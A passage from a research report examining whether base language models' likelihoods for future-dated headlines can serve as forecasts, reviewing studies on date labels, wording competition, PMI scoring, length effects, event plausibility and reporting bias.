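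So a model can repeat a date correctly and still write as if it were in the period of its training data. The test is harsh for forecasting purposes because most of the 351 years are far from the present and only an exact match counts. Among the eight years reported in detail, OLMo 2 changed tense at 2029 when told that the year was 2029, but at 2024 when told that it was 2041.

A preference for "will" would do little direct harm to an outcome pair, because both headlines are normally in the same tense. But a model that writes as if it were still 2023 may also assume other facts from that year, such as its interest rates and office-holders. A more direct test would be to give a base model a news dateline from 2030 and measure the tense it uses for events in 2028. This would take little computing, but no such result appears to exist.

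### Dates in the training text

Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably train a model to generalize to the future even if it doesn't do so by default. One of their proposals is to label every training document with its true date and web address. A forecaster could then put a future date in the label, where the model would be less likely to treat it as fiction than if it appeared in the text. The labels would have to be accurate during training, because a model trained on some false labels could treat a future date as another error. Using false or future labels after training would not cause this problem.

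Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) had already tested a simple version of this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They continued training Google's T5 on news from 2010 to 2018, having it fill in missing names and dates in sentences. They trained one version on the sentences alone and another with a label such as "year: 2014" before each sentence. They then tested both on news from 2019 and 2020, so the second version was given year labels that had not appeared in this continued training.

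The labels helped more on the new years than on the old ones. Perplexity on the missing words fell from 11.68 to 11.33 for 2010–18 and from 14.37 to 13.58 for 2019–20. Most of the gap between the two periods remained, and other models also do worse on later news. *Dated Data* (2024) found that the perplexity of several models on New York Times articles rose in early 2020, when the web data in their training set ended. Still, the result suggests that a model need not treat an unfamiliar future label as meaningless.

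Dhingra and colleagues also built a set of about 50,000 questions on facts that change over time, such as which football club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. On the 2019–20 questions, the labels raised the score, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 19.8 to 22.2 out of 100. None of the models correctly predicted facts that changed after the training period. The labeled version did better because it kept giving answers that were true in 2018, while the unlabeled version often gave an older or more famous name. When the year was given as 2019, the unlabeled version named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve, while the labeled version named Jerome Powell, who took over in 2018.

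This helps a forecast because most things don't change in a given year, but an outcome pair usually concerns something that might. For those questions, it matters more whether the model becomes less confident as the date moves further from the training data. Dhingra and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018 and asked them again for each year up to 2029. The probability of the 2018 answer declined in all the models. In the labeled version, it declined faster for facts with several answers over the decade than for facts with only one.

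They also wrote 86 questions about the future and measured how widely the models spread their probability over a fixed list of cities or countries. Some of the answers should change often, such as the site of the next NBA All-Star Game, and others almost never, such as the location of the Space Needle. A T5 model without the news training spread its probability equally widely whatever the year. Both news-trained versions spread theirs more widely for later years, and most widely for the facts that change often. Even the version without labels responded sensibly to a phrase such as "In 2025", so ordinary base models trained on many years of dated news may do so too. The labeled version's confidence about stable facts stayed close to its original level until 2022, four years past its news data, and then fell, even for landmarks.

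The researchers point out that they chose the 86 questions by hand and that the measure combines different sources of uncertainty. They also didn't compare the probabilities with outcomes, so the pattern is reasonable but the probabilities might not be calibrated. The task also differs from headline scoring because the model fills in a name using the words on both sides of the gap.

### Training a model on the past to predict later text

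Hubinger and colleagues' other proposal is to train a model on its data in order of date, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text, as a forecaster does. They note that if the data arrives continuously, nearly all the model's practice is in predicting a moment ahead, while long gaps between batches give it very few examples of predicting further ahead. Results from Dhingra and colleagues suggest another problem, which is that training a model only on the newest year of news makes it forget facts from earlier years. Mixing old and new articles largely avoided this when the articles carried year labels, but the mixed articles are no longer in order of date.

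Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, tried a more limited version. They trained models on abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019, used those from 2020 to choose settings, and tested the models on abstracts from 2021. They started with GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, and added a small network that tracks each word's use over the previous years and raises or lowers its score for the coming year. The word "pretrain", for example, became much more common after 2018, so a model that follows the trend should assign it a higher probability in the coming year.

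One version of the network uses only each word's frequency. A more elaborate version also uses the contexts where each word has appeared, and sets the strength of the adjustment based on the sentence so far. The table gives perplexity on the 2021 abstracts (lower is better). Content words exclude common words such as "the" and "paper".

| Model | All words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on all earlier abstracts | 22.76 | 102.03 |
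| GPT-2 trained on the three latest years | 21.06 | 92.06 |
| With word-frequency trends | 20.20 | 87.68 |
| With trends in context | 19.81 | 82.43 |

Using trends in past text therefore improves the likelihood of later text more than just training on the latest material does. Word counts alone account for nearly half of the improvement over the three-year model on content words. A version that used contexts without adjusting to the sentence did worse than ordinary GPT-2, because it brought in fashionable terms where they didn't fit.

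Human raters found a new or currently popular method in 50% of the abstracts generated by the best model and in 25% of those generated by GPT-2 trained on all years. The published overall averages for these two models don't match their individual ratings, so the perplexity results are better evidence.

These models show that some features of future text are predictable, but these are mostly matters of vocabulary. Li and Flanigan say that random events, new names and chance discoveries can't be predicted. A network can learn that "pretrain" is becoming more common, but a rate decision offers no comparable trend, since "cuts" and "holds" both appear in financial news every year. Perplexity could improve a great deal without the network's odds between those two words becoming more accurate.

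### Scoring the date instead of the headline

A forecaster can also reverse the calculation and estimate how probable the date is, given the text. *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) does this with TLM-1 (Temporal Language Model 1), a relative of Google's BERT, which fills gaps in a text using the words before and after them.

Duderstadt and Helm further trained an existing model on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, including newspapers, fiction, academic writing and film subtitles. They added 30 time tokens to its vocabulary, one for each year, and put the matching token at the start of every text. During training, the model had to restore some hidden words and the time token, which was hidden 90% of the time. By the end, its top prediction for the year was correct 70% of the time, against about 3% for random guessing. That figure comes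 from the training run, and accuracy on unfamiliar documents may be lower.

Let *C* be a sentence with a gap, *F* a word that could fill it, and *T* a year. Bayes' rule gives

P(F | C; T) = P(T | F; C) × P(F | C) / P(T | C)

The left side is the probability of the word given the sentence and the year, which direct scoring measures. To get P(T | F; C), Duderstadt and Helm fill in the word, hide the time token and read off the probability of each year. To get P(T | C), they hide both the word and the year. P(F | C) is the prior probability of the word when the year is unknown.

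Duderstadt and Helm tried this on the sentence "President [MASK] made a speech today", where [MASK] is the missing word. With direct scoring, Obama was the most probable name for every year from 1990 to 2019, because the time token made too little difference. They suspect that the training data was unbalanced or that the original model, which had no time tokens, had a strong prior for Obama. As an invented example, suppose the prior is 0.9 for Obama and 0.02 for Clinton. Even if the year 1995 favors Clinton by ten to one, the products are 0.9 and 0.2, so Obama still gets 82% of their total.

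They solve this by replacing the prior with one that gives equal probability to a small set of plausible words, here the model's top four, and excludes all others. The most probable name then matched the presidents' actual terms. Direct scoring had not shown that the model had learned which president belonged to which year.

This is a reason for caution about headline scoring, which also uses the likelihood of a text directly after a date. But the evidence is only one sentence tested on a small model, and the training method may have made the problem worse. The time token was hidden 90% of the time, so the model seldom had a year to use when filling in words. Duderstadt and Helm suspect that hiding the token less often would improve direct scoring but worsen dating. Dhingra and colleagues always showed their model the label, and the model did use it.

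### What a uniform prior does to a forecast

For a pair of outcomes, the uniform prior gives each headline a 50% probability before the date is considered. P(T | C) is the same for both headlines and cancels, so the odds between them are the ratio of their values of P(T | F; C). These odds measure how much more likely the date is given one headline than the other, without accounting for how common each outcome is.

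Suppose a central bank cuts rates at 30% of its meetings in every year. The date then gives no information about the outcome, so the method gives 50%. If a particular year is twice as probable given the headline about a cut as given the one about a hold, the method gives 67%. With the correct prior of 30%, the odds should be 3/7 × 2, or a probability of 46%. For an event with a prior of 1%, the same evidence should give about 2%, but the uniform prior still gives 67%. Duderstadt and Helm wanted to follow changes in language, where equal priors do little harm. A forecaster would have to add the base rate from an outside source, such as the bank's record of decisions.

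Used that way, scoring by date can remove a distortion that direct scoring leaves in. In the newspaper example from the previous section, reporting and wording multiplied the odds of a cut by eight, so the headline odds averaged over all years were 24 to 7. In a year when the true odds of a cut are twice as high as usual, the headline odds are 48 to 7. An ideal model's date probabilities give the ratio of these two figures, which is 2. Multiplying the recorded odds of 3 to 7 by 2 gives the correct odds of 6 to 7, or 46%. This works only if the factor of eight stays the same from year to year and the event is of a kind that recurs, so that it has a base rate.

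### Dates beyond the last time token

TLM-1 can't forecast as it stands because its last time token is for 2019. Each time token corresponds to a list of numbers inside the model, and all 30 lists were identical before training. Afterwards they lay along a curve in almost perfect chronological order, although the training method didn't include any information about which years were adjacent. Duderstadt and Helm suggest extending the curve to create an artificial token for a later year, which they conjecture could be used to forecast the likelihood of future language. They haven't tested this. The extended curve might continue gradual trends in language, as Li and Flanigan's network does, but it's unclear how it could contain information about the result of a particular meeting.

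The method is also hard to apply to common base models, which process text from left to right. The model can't use the headline to estimate the date if the date comes first, and it can't use the date to predict the headline if the date comes last. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible solution, which they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The developer inserts the date label at random points in the training documents, so the model is trained both to continue a text after a date and to date the text it has just read. The probabilities from these two tasks might still be inconsistent with each other.

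A forecaster using an existing base model could put the headline first and score a date that follows it. For years after the training cutoff, the original objection still applies. Training documents with such dates are mostly plans, predictions, fiction and errors, so the score may reflect which outcome is more common in those documents.

*Time-R1* (2025) takes a model whose knowledge ends in 2023 and rewards it for predicting the dates of more recent news events from a headline and abstract. This gives the model practice with dates after its original cutoff, and the task is close to scoring by date. But the model answers with a single date, whereas a forecaster needs the probability of one fixed date under each of two headlines. The training also treats the reported event as given, and the model learns to predict only its date, so it gets no practice in choosing between a cut and a hold.

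## Experiments on wording and competing phrasings

Even if a model treats a dateline as genuine, the odds between two headlines depend partly on how the forecaster words them, as the newspaper example showed. Researchers who use likelihoods to choose between exam answers have measured the same problem and tried to correct for it. Their experiments mostly use quiz questions and short invented sentences, so they are only indirect evidence about headlines.

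### How wordings compete

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different strings that can mean the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to "PC" is unavailable to "computer". If a question lists only "computer" as an answer, that answer's score leaves out the probability of "PC", and a wrong answer with one common name may score higher.

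For example, a quiz asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a similar answer that isn't on the list, and so rank "puddle" above "whirlpool bath". GPT-3, an OpenAI base model from 2020, correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

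Small changes in wording can greatly change a phrase's likelihood. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first phrase about 55 times as likely. If one headline in an outcome pair had similarly unusual wording, even odds would become about 55 to 1.

### Dividing by a neutral prompt

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this with a score they call domain-conditional PMI. PMI is short for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much one thing raises the probability of another. The score divides an answer's likelihood in context by its likelihood after a neutral prompt:

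score = P(answer | context) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.1% after the question and 0.001% after the words "the answer is:" alone, while "puddle" has 0.5% and 0.05%. "Puddle" is more likely after the question, but the question makes it only 10 times as probable, compared with 100 times for "whirlpool bath". Ranking the answers by this ratio therefore puts "whirlpool bath" first.

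The neutral prompt has to come from the same kind of text as the question. Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates varied wildly when nothing came before the answer, because models aren't trained to score excerpts without context. For a headline, a neutral prompt might be the same dateline without the year.

They tested the score on 16 sets of questions, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 base models of eight sizes. Depending on model size, the score had the best or tied-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. This table gives the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy, in percent, on five of the sets.

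| Question set | Likelihood | Average log-probability per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC Easy (school science tests) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The gains are large on some sets, but it's less clear that they come from removing competition. Holtzman and colleagues checked this by reversing COPA's sentences. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", instead of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The scored words are then the same for every option, so wordings can't compete. The log-probability was about −12 for both 3 AM and 3:30AM, as it should be.

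If competition were the main problem, plain likelihoods should do better on the reversed questions than on the originals. They did in four of the eight models but did worse in three, including the two largest. With plain likelihoods, the largest model scored 83.6% on the reversed questions and 85.2% on the originals, where the PMI score reached 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which could explain the shortfall. Another possible explanation is that the PMI score helps for reasons other than competition.

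The PMI score also corrects only for the wording of the answers. On a set of questions about whether a text is positive or negative, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy with the PMI score averaged 74.8% over 15 phrasings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 14 points. With plain likelihoods, it averaged 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. The phrasing of the dateline and any text below it could therefore still affect a forecast that uses the PMI score.

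### What the division costs a forecaster

A headline can be probable because its wording is common or because the event it reports is common. Dividing by the headline's probability after a neutral prompt removes both effects. Suppose one party has won 90% of the elections for a safe parliamentary seat, and a model gives 9 to 1 odds for the headline reporting its win over the one reporting its loss. If the dateline contains no news about the coming election, each headline is as probable after the dateline as after the neutral prompt. Both scores are then 1, so the method gives the two outcomes equal probability.

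Adding evidence to the context doesn't fix this, as the next table shows. The correct odds are the base odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by the effect of the evidence, but the PMI score leaves out the base odds.

| Effect of the evidence on the favorite's odds | Correct probability of a win | Probability from the PMI scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| Triples them | 96% | 75% |
| Halves them | 82% | 33% |

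In the last row, the forecaster would bet on a party that has less than a one-in-five chance. The uniform prior that Duderstadt and Helm used when they scored the date instead of the word has the same fault. The faults match because the PMI score ranks answers by how probable the context is given the answer.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, describe a version of this problem for exams. An answer that is "popular" under the model, meaning that it fits many questions, gets an artificially low score. ARC Easy may show the effect. The PMI score did about ten points worse there than plain likelihoods, and according to Holtzman and colleagues, the correct answers include many stock phrases that are likely in any science text.

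As with scoring by date, the score can still be useful as a measure of evidence if the forecaster multiplies it by an outside base rate, such as one from the seat's past results.

### When competition can't change the ranking

Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out how much harm competition can do. They add up the probabilities of all the listed answers and call the rest, at worst, the amount that synonyms could have taken. If the rest is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, competition can't have changed which one comes first:

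1 − (sum of the listed answers) < P(first) − P(second)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if all of the remaining 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for puddles would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still rank first.

With only two listed texts, the second one's probability cancels from both sides and the condition becomes P(first) > 0.5, so the first headline would need more than half of all the probability under its dateline. In the invented rate-decision example at the start of this report, the two headlines had probabilities of about 0.17% and 0.15%. The gap between them is less than 0.02 percentage points, and everything else has 99.7%. Most of that 99.7% has nothing to do with interest rates, but the guarantee doesn't separate the relevant part from the rest. Longer headlines are even less probable, so no realistic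 pair of full headlines comes close to meeting the condition.

The guarantee also covers only the ranking, but a forecaster needs the probability. In the bath example, the implied probability of "whirlpool bath" is 0.55 / 0.90, or 61%. It would be 55% if the missing 0.10 all belonged to "puddle", and 65% if it all belonged to "whirlpool bath". So even when a model passes the test, the probability could fall anywhere in a ten-point range.

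Answers to quiz questions often fail the test too. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried six models on three sets of questions. When the prompt gave davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, a question without its answer options, 0% to 7.3% of questions passed the test, depending on the set and on how many solved examples came first. When the prompt listed the options by letter and included one solved example, about 88% to 93% passed.

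Moving probability onto the listed answers made the instruction-trained FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 more accurate. But two base models, GPT-3's smaller curie and Meta's OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt did not show the options, which is when competition could do the most harm. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend that users of base models leave the options out and apply a correction such as the PMI score. This is discouraging for a forecaster, because a prompt that offers the two outcomes as options A and B would satisfy the guarantee but would replace the news text with an exam question and might make the base model's judgment worse.

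### Likelihoods compared with answers to a prompt

Despite these problems, measuring sentence likelihoods often reveals more than asking the same model a question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on tasks where the correct answer was clear. For one task they used 395 pairs of sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They compared the probabilities of the two words directly, and they also asked the model, in three different phrasings, which word was more likely to come next.

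They also built a test from news the models had not seen. For 222 American articles from 20–26 March 2023, they gave each model the headline and the first sentence without its last word, then measured the probability it assigned to the missing word. The GPT models' training data ended in 2019 or 2021, and the three other models, all versions of Google's Flan-T5, came out in 2022. The word-prediction task combined these articles with a set of simple factual sentences.

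Direct measurement nearly always did best across these tasks and two others on grammar, with exceptions including the smallest Flan-T5 on word prediction. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, GPT-3.5 chose the better of two sentences 60% of the time by direct likelihood and 80% of the time when prompted to choose. Hu and Levy found that prompted answers agreed less with the direct probabilities as the prompts moved further from plain next-word prediction.

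The news task is less similar to headline scoring than it appears, because the model already had the headline and the last word of an opening sentence seldom determines who won or what a bank did. The prompts also differ from the verbal elicitation that forecasters use, since they asked about the next word rather than the event. Only one of the six models, text-curie-001, had no post-training.

### Plausible and implausible events

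Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether a model gives a higher likelihood to the event that is more likely in the real world, which is closer to a forecast. In their main set of sentence pairs, the two nouns swap roles. "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher", which is impossible, and "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny", which is only unlikely. Because both sentences in a pair contain the same words, differences in word frequency can't explain why one gets a higher likelihood.

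Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested newer models on these sentences in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*. The table shows how often each base model gave the plausible sentence the higher likelihood. Guessing would score 50%. The figures for people come from their average plausibility ratings for each sentence.

| | Study | Plausible vs. impossible | Plausible vs. unlikely |
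|---|---|---|---|
| People | both | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2022 | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2022 | 93% | 75% |
| MPT (30 billion) | 2022 | 97% | 84% |
| MPT (7 billion) | 2024 | 93% | 71% |
| Falcon (7 billion) | 2024 | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 2024 | 95% | 82% |

The models are good at ruling out impossible events but clearly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasting questions usually require the second skill, and they are often even harder because both outcomes are plausible. In the 2022 study, accuracy on the unlikely events rose steadily with model size, so larger base models may have closed some of the gap.

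A forecaster also needs the size of the likelihood difference to be informative, and the evidence for that is weaker. Kauf and colleagues compared the likelihood of each sentence in the 2022 study with its plausibility rating. The average correlation was 0.59 for the pairs with impossible versions but only 0.17 for the pairs with unlikely ones. These correlations mix sentences about different events, so differences in vocabulary lower them, and comparing matched pairs would avoid some of that. Still, the result shows that a sentence's likelihood on its own is a poor guide to how likely the event is. None of these experiments tested whether pairs with odds of three to one come out the expected way three times in four.

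The 2024 study also compared likelihoods with prompts. On the nanny-and-boy sentences, the Mistral base model scored 82% by likelihood and 63% when prompted to pick the more plausible of two numbered sentences. It scored 50% when prompted to say whether each sentence, shown alone, was plausible. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the prompts.

Mistral's likelihood score fell from 82% to 73% after instruction training, but the instruction-trained version scored 84% with the two-sentence prompt, the best result of any 7-billion-parameter model on these sentences. So the choice between scoring and asking depends on the model. These are small models from 2023, so their trouble with prompts is little reason to expect the same from a current assistant. The fall in Mistral's likelihood score matters more for headline scoring because it's another sign that post-training can damage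 the likelihoods, although the other two models' likelihoods changed less.

### Tests on more recent base models

Michaelov and colleagues, who gave the parking-ticket example, ran their 2025 tests on 35 base models from ten families, including Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. They used 154 sentence pairs for each English comparison and 57 for each Mandarin one. A typical English set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends with "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The last two are impossible, but "medication", unlike "stamp", is related to curing diseases.

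The models usually preferred "doctor" to either impossible ending, but they made more mistakes when the impossible ending was related to the topic. Larger models weren't reliably better, and smaller models often beat them in the hardest comparison, between an unrelated person and a related object. This suggests that scale alone won't solve the problem, although the test was designed to be as misleading as possible.

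A familiar name in a headline may get a high likelihood because it is associated with the topic. Many articles mention the Federal Reserve and a famous chair together, so a headline that names this person may get a higher likelihood than one that names a less famous successor. The experiment doesn't show how large this effect is in news text.

A model may also assign different likelihoods to sentences about equally probable events. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but rated both kinds as having practically the same near-zero likelihood. If a model assigns very different likelihoods to sentences about the two kinds, the difference must come from something other than how often the events happen.

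An alternative is to estimate the event's probability from the model's internal activations instead of its output. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) describes a direction in these activations that separates sentences about probable and improbable events. A sentence's position along this direction correlated very well with people's ratings of how likely the event was, and less well with other properties, such as how easy the sentence is to picture. A measure like this could in principle avoid some of the effects of wording, but it would still need testing on future events and a way to convert positions into probabilities.

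No one appears to have compared the likelihoods that a base model released in 2026 assigns to plausible and implausible events. The closest recent evidence is Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' calibration results for base models on exam questions.

### Length

Small differences in style add up in headlines as well as in whole articles. Suppose two headlines have 12 tokens each, and the first has a log-probability that averages 0.2 natural-log units (nats) higher per token. The totals then differ by 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 nats, which gives odds of *e*^2.4, or about 11 to 1, in favor of the first headline and an implied probability of 92%. A difference of 0.2 nats per token could easily come from one headline sounding slightly more like a newspaper.

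Averaging per token is the usual way to reduce the effect of length, but it introduces a different error. If a model correctly gives odds of 20 to 1 between two 12-token headlines, their log-likelihoods differ by ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing by 12 leaves 0.25, and *e*^0.25 is about 1.3, so a 95% forecast becomes a 56% forecast and loses nearly all its information.

Averaging log-probability per token can reverse the ranking of headlines that differ in length. An 8-token headline with a total log-probability of −16 averages −2.0 per token, while a 12-token headline with a total of −20 averages −1.67. The short headline is about 55 times as likely as the long one, but it ranks lower on the per-token average.

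Averaging the log-probabilities of a text's tokens works well on some multiple-choice tests, such as HellaSwag, where it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy by about 20 points. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging may roughly approximate the PMI score. Developers choose tokens so that most are about equally common, so the number of tokens roughly indicates how improbable a text is before any context, which would explain why averaging helps to pick an answer. A forecaster, who needs a probability, would do better to choose headlines of equal length and keep the sum of the log-probabilities.

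### Corrections that keep the probabilities

The simplest precaution is to use one template for both outcomes, as in the rate-decision example. The two headlines then have the same style and similar length, but one may still be a more standard way to report its outcome than the other is.

In a contest between two sides, the forecaster can also swap the names, as in "Smith defeats Jones" and "Jones defeats Smith". Both headlines contain the same words, as do the sentences about the nanny and the boy. The 2022 study by Kauf and colleagues included 134 pairs in which either order is plausible, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback and the reverse, and the models scored both orders similarly. Swapping the names therefore doesn't seem to cause a large error by itself.

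Fame can still interfere if newspapers tend to begin headlines with the better-known name. Suppose the true log-odds of a Smith victory are 0.4, or 60%, and starting with "Smith" adds 0.8 to a headline's log-likelihood relative to starting with "Jones". The "defeats" pair then gives log-odds of 1.2, or 77%. A second pair, "Jones loses to Smith" and "Smith loses to Jones", reverses the names and gives −0.4, or 40%. Averaging the two log-odds recovers the true 0.4, but only if starting with "Smith" adds the same amount in both templates. Kauf and colleagues found that their models' scores carried over well between active and passive versions of a sentence but less well between versions with synonyms, so changing the verb is riskier than changing the word order.

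Many outcomes have no names to swap. For those, the forecaster can write several wordings of each outcome and add up their likelihoods. Wiegreffe and colleagues define the ideal total as the sum over every string with the same meaning, and note that the full list is rarely known. An incomplete list still gives the correct odds between two outcomes if it captures the same share of each one's probability, such as half. If it captures 80% for a rate cut and 40% for a hold, the odds of a cut against a hold are twice what they should be.

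Adding more wordings to the list may not improve the estimate much, because the common ones matter most. A wording with a log-probability of −20 is less than 2% as likely as one with −16. The total is also too high if one wording is the beginning of another. The probability of "Bank cuts rates" already includes that of "Bank cuts rates by a quarter point", so adding both counts the longer headline twice. Ending each headline with a line break avoids this. Sampling articles under the dateline could show which common wordings are missing from the list.

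A forecaster can also reverse the order, as Holtzman and colleagues did with COPA, by writing a report of each outcome and scoring the same paragraph, such as one on the latest polls, after each report. Since the scored text doesn't change, different wordings of it can't compete for probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which scoring the question after the answer made GPT-2's results less variable and improved its worst-case accuracy. The result is again a measure of evidence, so the forecaster still needs base odds. If the polling paragraph is half as probable after the favorite's victory as after its defeat, base odds of 9 to 1 on the favorite become 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The paragraph would also have to make sense after a report of the result, whereas newspapers normally print polls before the result is known.

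Some experimental evidence supports scoring only the word where the headlines diverge. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues gave their 2024 models sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween" but not after "Anna was definitely a very cute child". In 97% to 99% of the 100 items, the base models gave the key word, such as "beak", a higher probability after the sentence that fit. When the researchers scored the whole sentence instead, the figure fell to 76% to 79%.

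The reason appears to be that a model adapts once it has processed the surprising word. After "beak", a yellow tail is no longer unexpected, and in some cases the later words were more probable in the wrong context than in the right one. The same could happen with headlines. A model may assign "cuts" a very low probability and then assign "interest rates" a high one, so the later words would dilute the signal or add noise.

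The drawback, as the first rate-decision example showed, is that "holds" may also begin a headline about a press conference. A forecaster can reduce this ambiguity by putting the outcome last in a fixed form, such as "Bank of England interest rate decision:" followed by "cut" or "hold", where few unrelated words fit. One run of the model also gives the probability of every possible next token, so the forecaster can add up the probabilities of "cut", "lowered" and "reduced" without scoring each separately, provided each is a single token or begins with a distinctive one.

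In this form, the answers might receive enough probability to satisfy Wiegreffe and colleagues' condition, especially after a list of earlier decisions in the same words. They didn't test questions that share a fixed set of answers, but they suggest that examples may have a larger effect on such questions. The list would have to match the bank's real record, because a model may repeat "hold" simply because the word has just appeared nine times.

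## Which outcomes get written about

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Matching the wording of two headlines doesn't remove this bias if newspapers seldom print one of them. In the newspaper example, half of the decisions to hold interest rates went unreported, so the headline odds favored a cut too strongly even after the forecaster added up the probabilities of every wording. Researchers have measured reporting bias in web text, language models and newspapers, but apparently not in the likelihoods of future-dated headlines.

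### Murders, breaths and plane crashes

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) counts phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". The paper also compares mentions of crashes with US crash statistics for 2006. The last column here is the ratio of the two figures.

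| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough comparison, but that mismatch alone can't explain a difference this large.

Gordon and Van Durme begin their explanation with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore leave out what everyone expects. They also write about what they care about, even when it isn't surprising, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. The bias varies with the kind of text, since sports pages over-report matches and business papers over-report business.

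They also counted 66,011 uses of "won the race" and 10,430 of "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. This imbalance matters even for events that newspapers always cover. A forecaster who compares "Smith wins" with "Smith loses" would probably overestimate every candidate's chances. Comparing "Smith wins" with "Jones wins" avoids this.

### Whether language models correct the bias

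A model could in principle learn that people breathe more often than they murder, even if its training text mentions murder more. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested this in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* They estimated from US statistics how often people do various things in a lifetime, then gave three models phrases such as "The person is" and scored the verbs that came next. They compared the results with the real frequencies using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The divergence was 2.94 for counts of web phrases, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were therefore further from the real frequencies than the counts were, mostly because they overestimated rare events such as dying.

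BERT also favored winners. After "The person", it gave "wins" and "won" a combined 19.2%, and "loses" and "lost" 4.8%.

Of the three models, only GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, as the models used for headline scoring do, and its result is doubtful. Its top ten verbs had exactly the same scores after "The person" as after "The person is", which is very unlikely for real next-word probabilities. The experiment is therefore better evidence about models that fill in missing words than about base models.

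Later work on larger models is more encouraging. Much of it concerns color, because people seldom mention a color that everyone expects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers are less likely to mention any color for objects with one typical color. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana".

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", and compared the answers with human judgments of the colors of 521 objects. For objects with one typical color, phrase counts from books gave the right color 43.9% of the time and GPT-2 XL 40.4%. Given five solved examples, GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 53.5% and its 175-billion-parameter version 82.3%. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion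 parameters, scored 80.8%. As PaLM grew, its answers agreed more with people and slightly less with the phrase counts.

The results show that a large model may have more accurate information about frequencies than its training text seems to contain. But the word "most" in that prompt cues the model to give a true generalization. A headline has no such cue, so scoring one might not draw on this information.

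Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias partly explains why their models had more trouble with unlikely events than with impossible ones. If writers focus on unlikely events and leave likely ones unstated, a model may treat both as about equally common.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found a bias in the captions used to train models that link images with text. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of images, use a negation to describe something visible in the image. For example, people don't normally caption a photo of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots". The models did poorly on negation, counting, and spatial and temporal relations. None of the use of more data, larger models or captions translated from other languages solved the problem, but training on captions from people instructed to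 include such details helped.

Kamath and colleagues explain why color is easier for a model to learn. A black shoe and a black horse are similar in color, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. The models and tests in their study are very different from news forecasting, but a war that doesn't start seems more like an absent object, such as the missing parrot, than like an object's color, such as the banana's yellow.

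### Coverage of deaths, disasters and jobs

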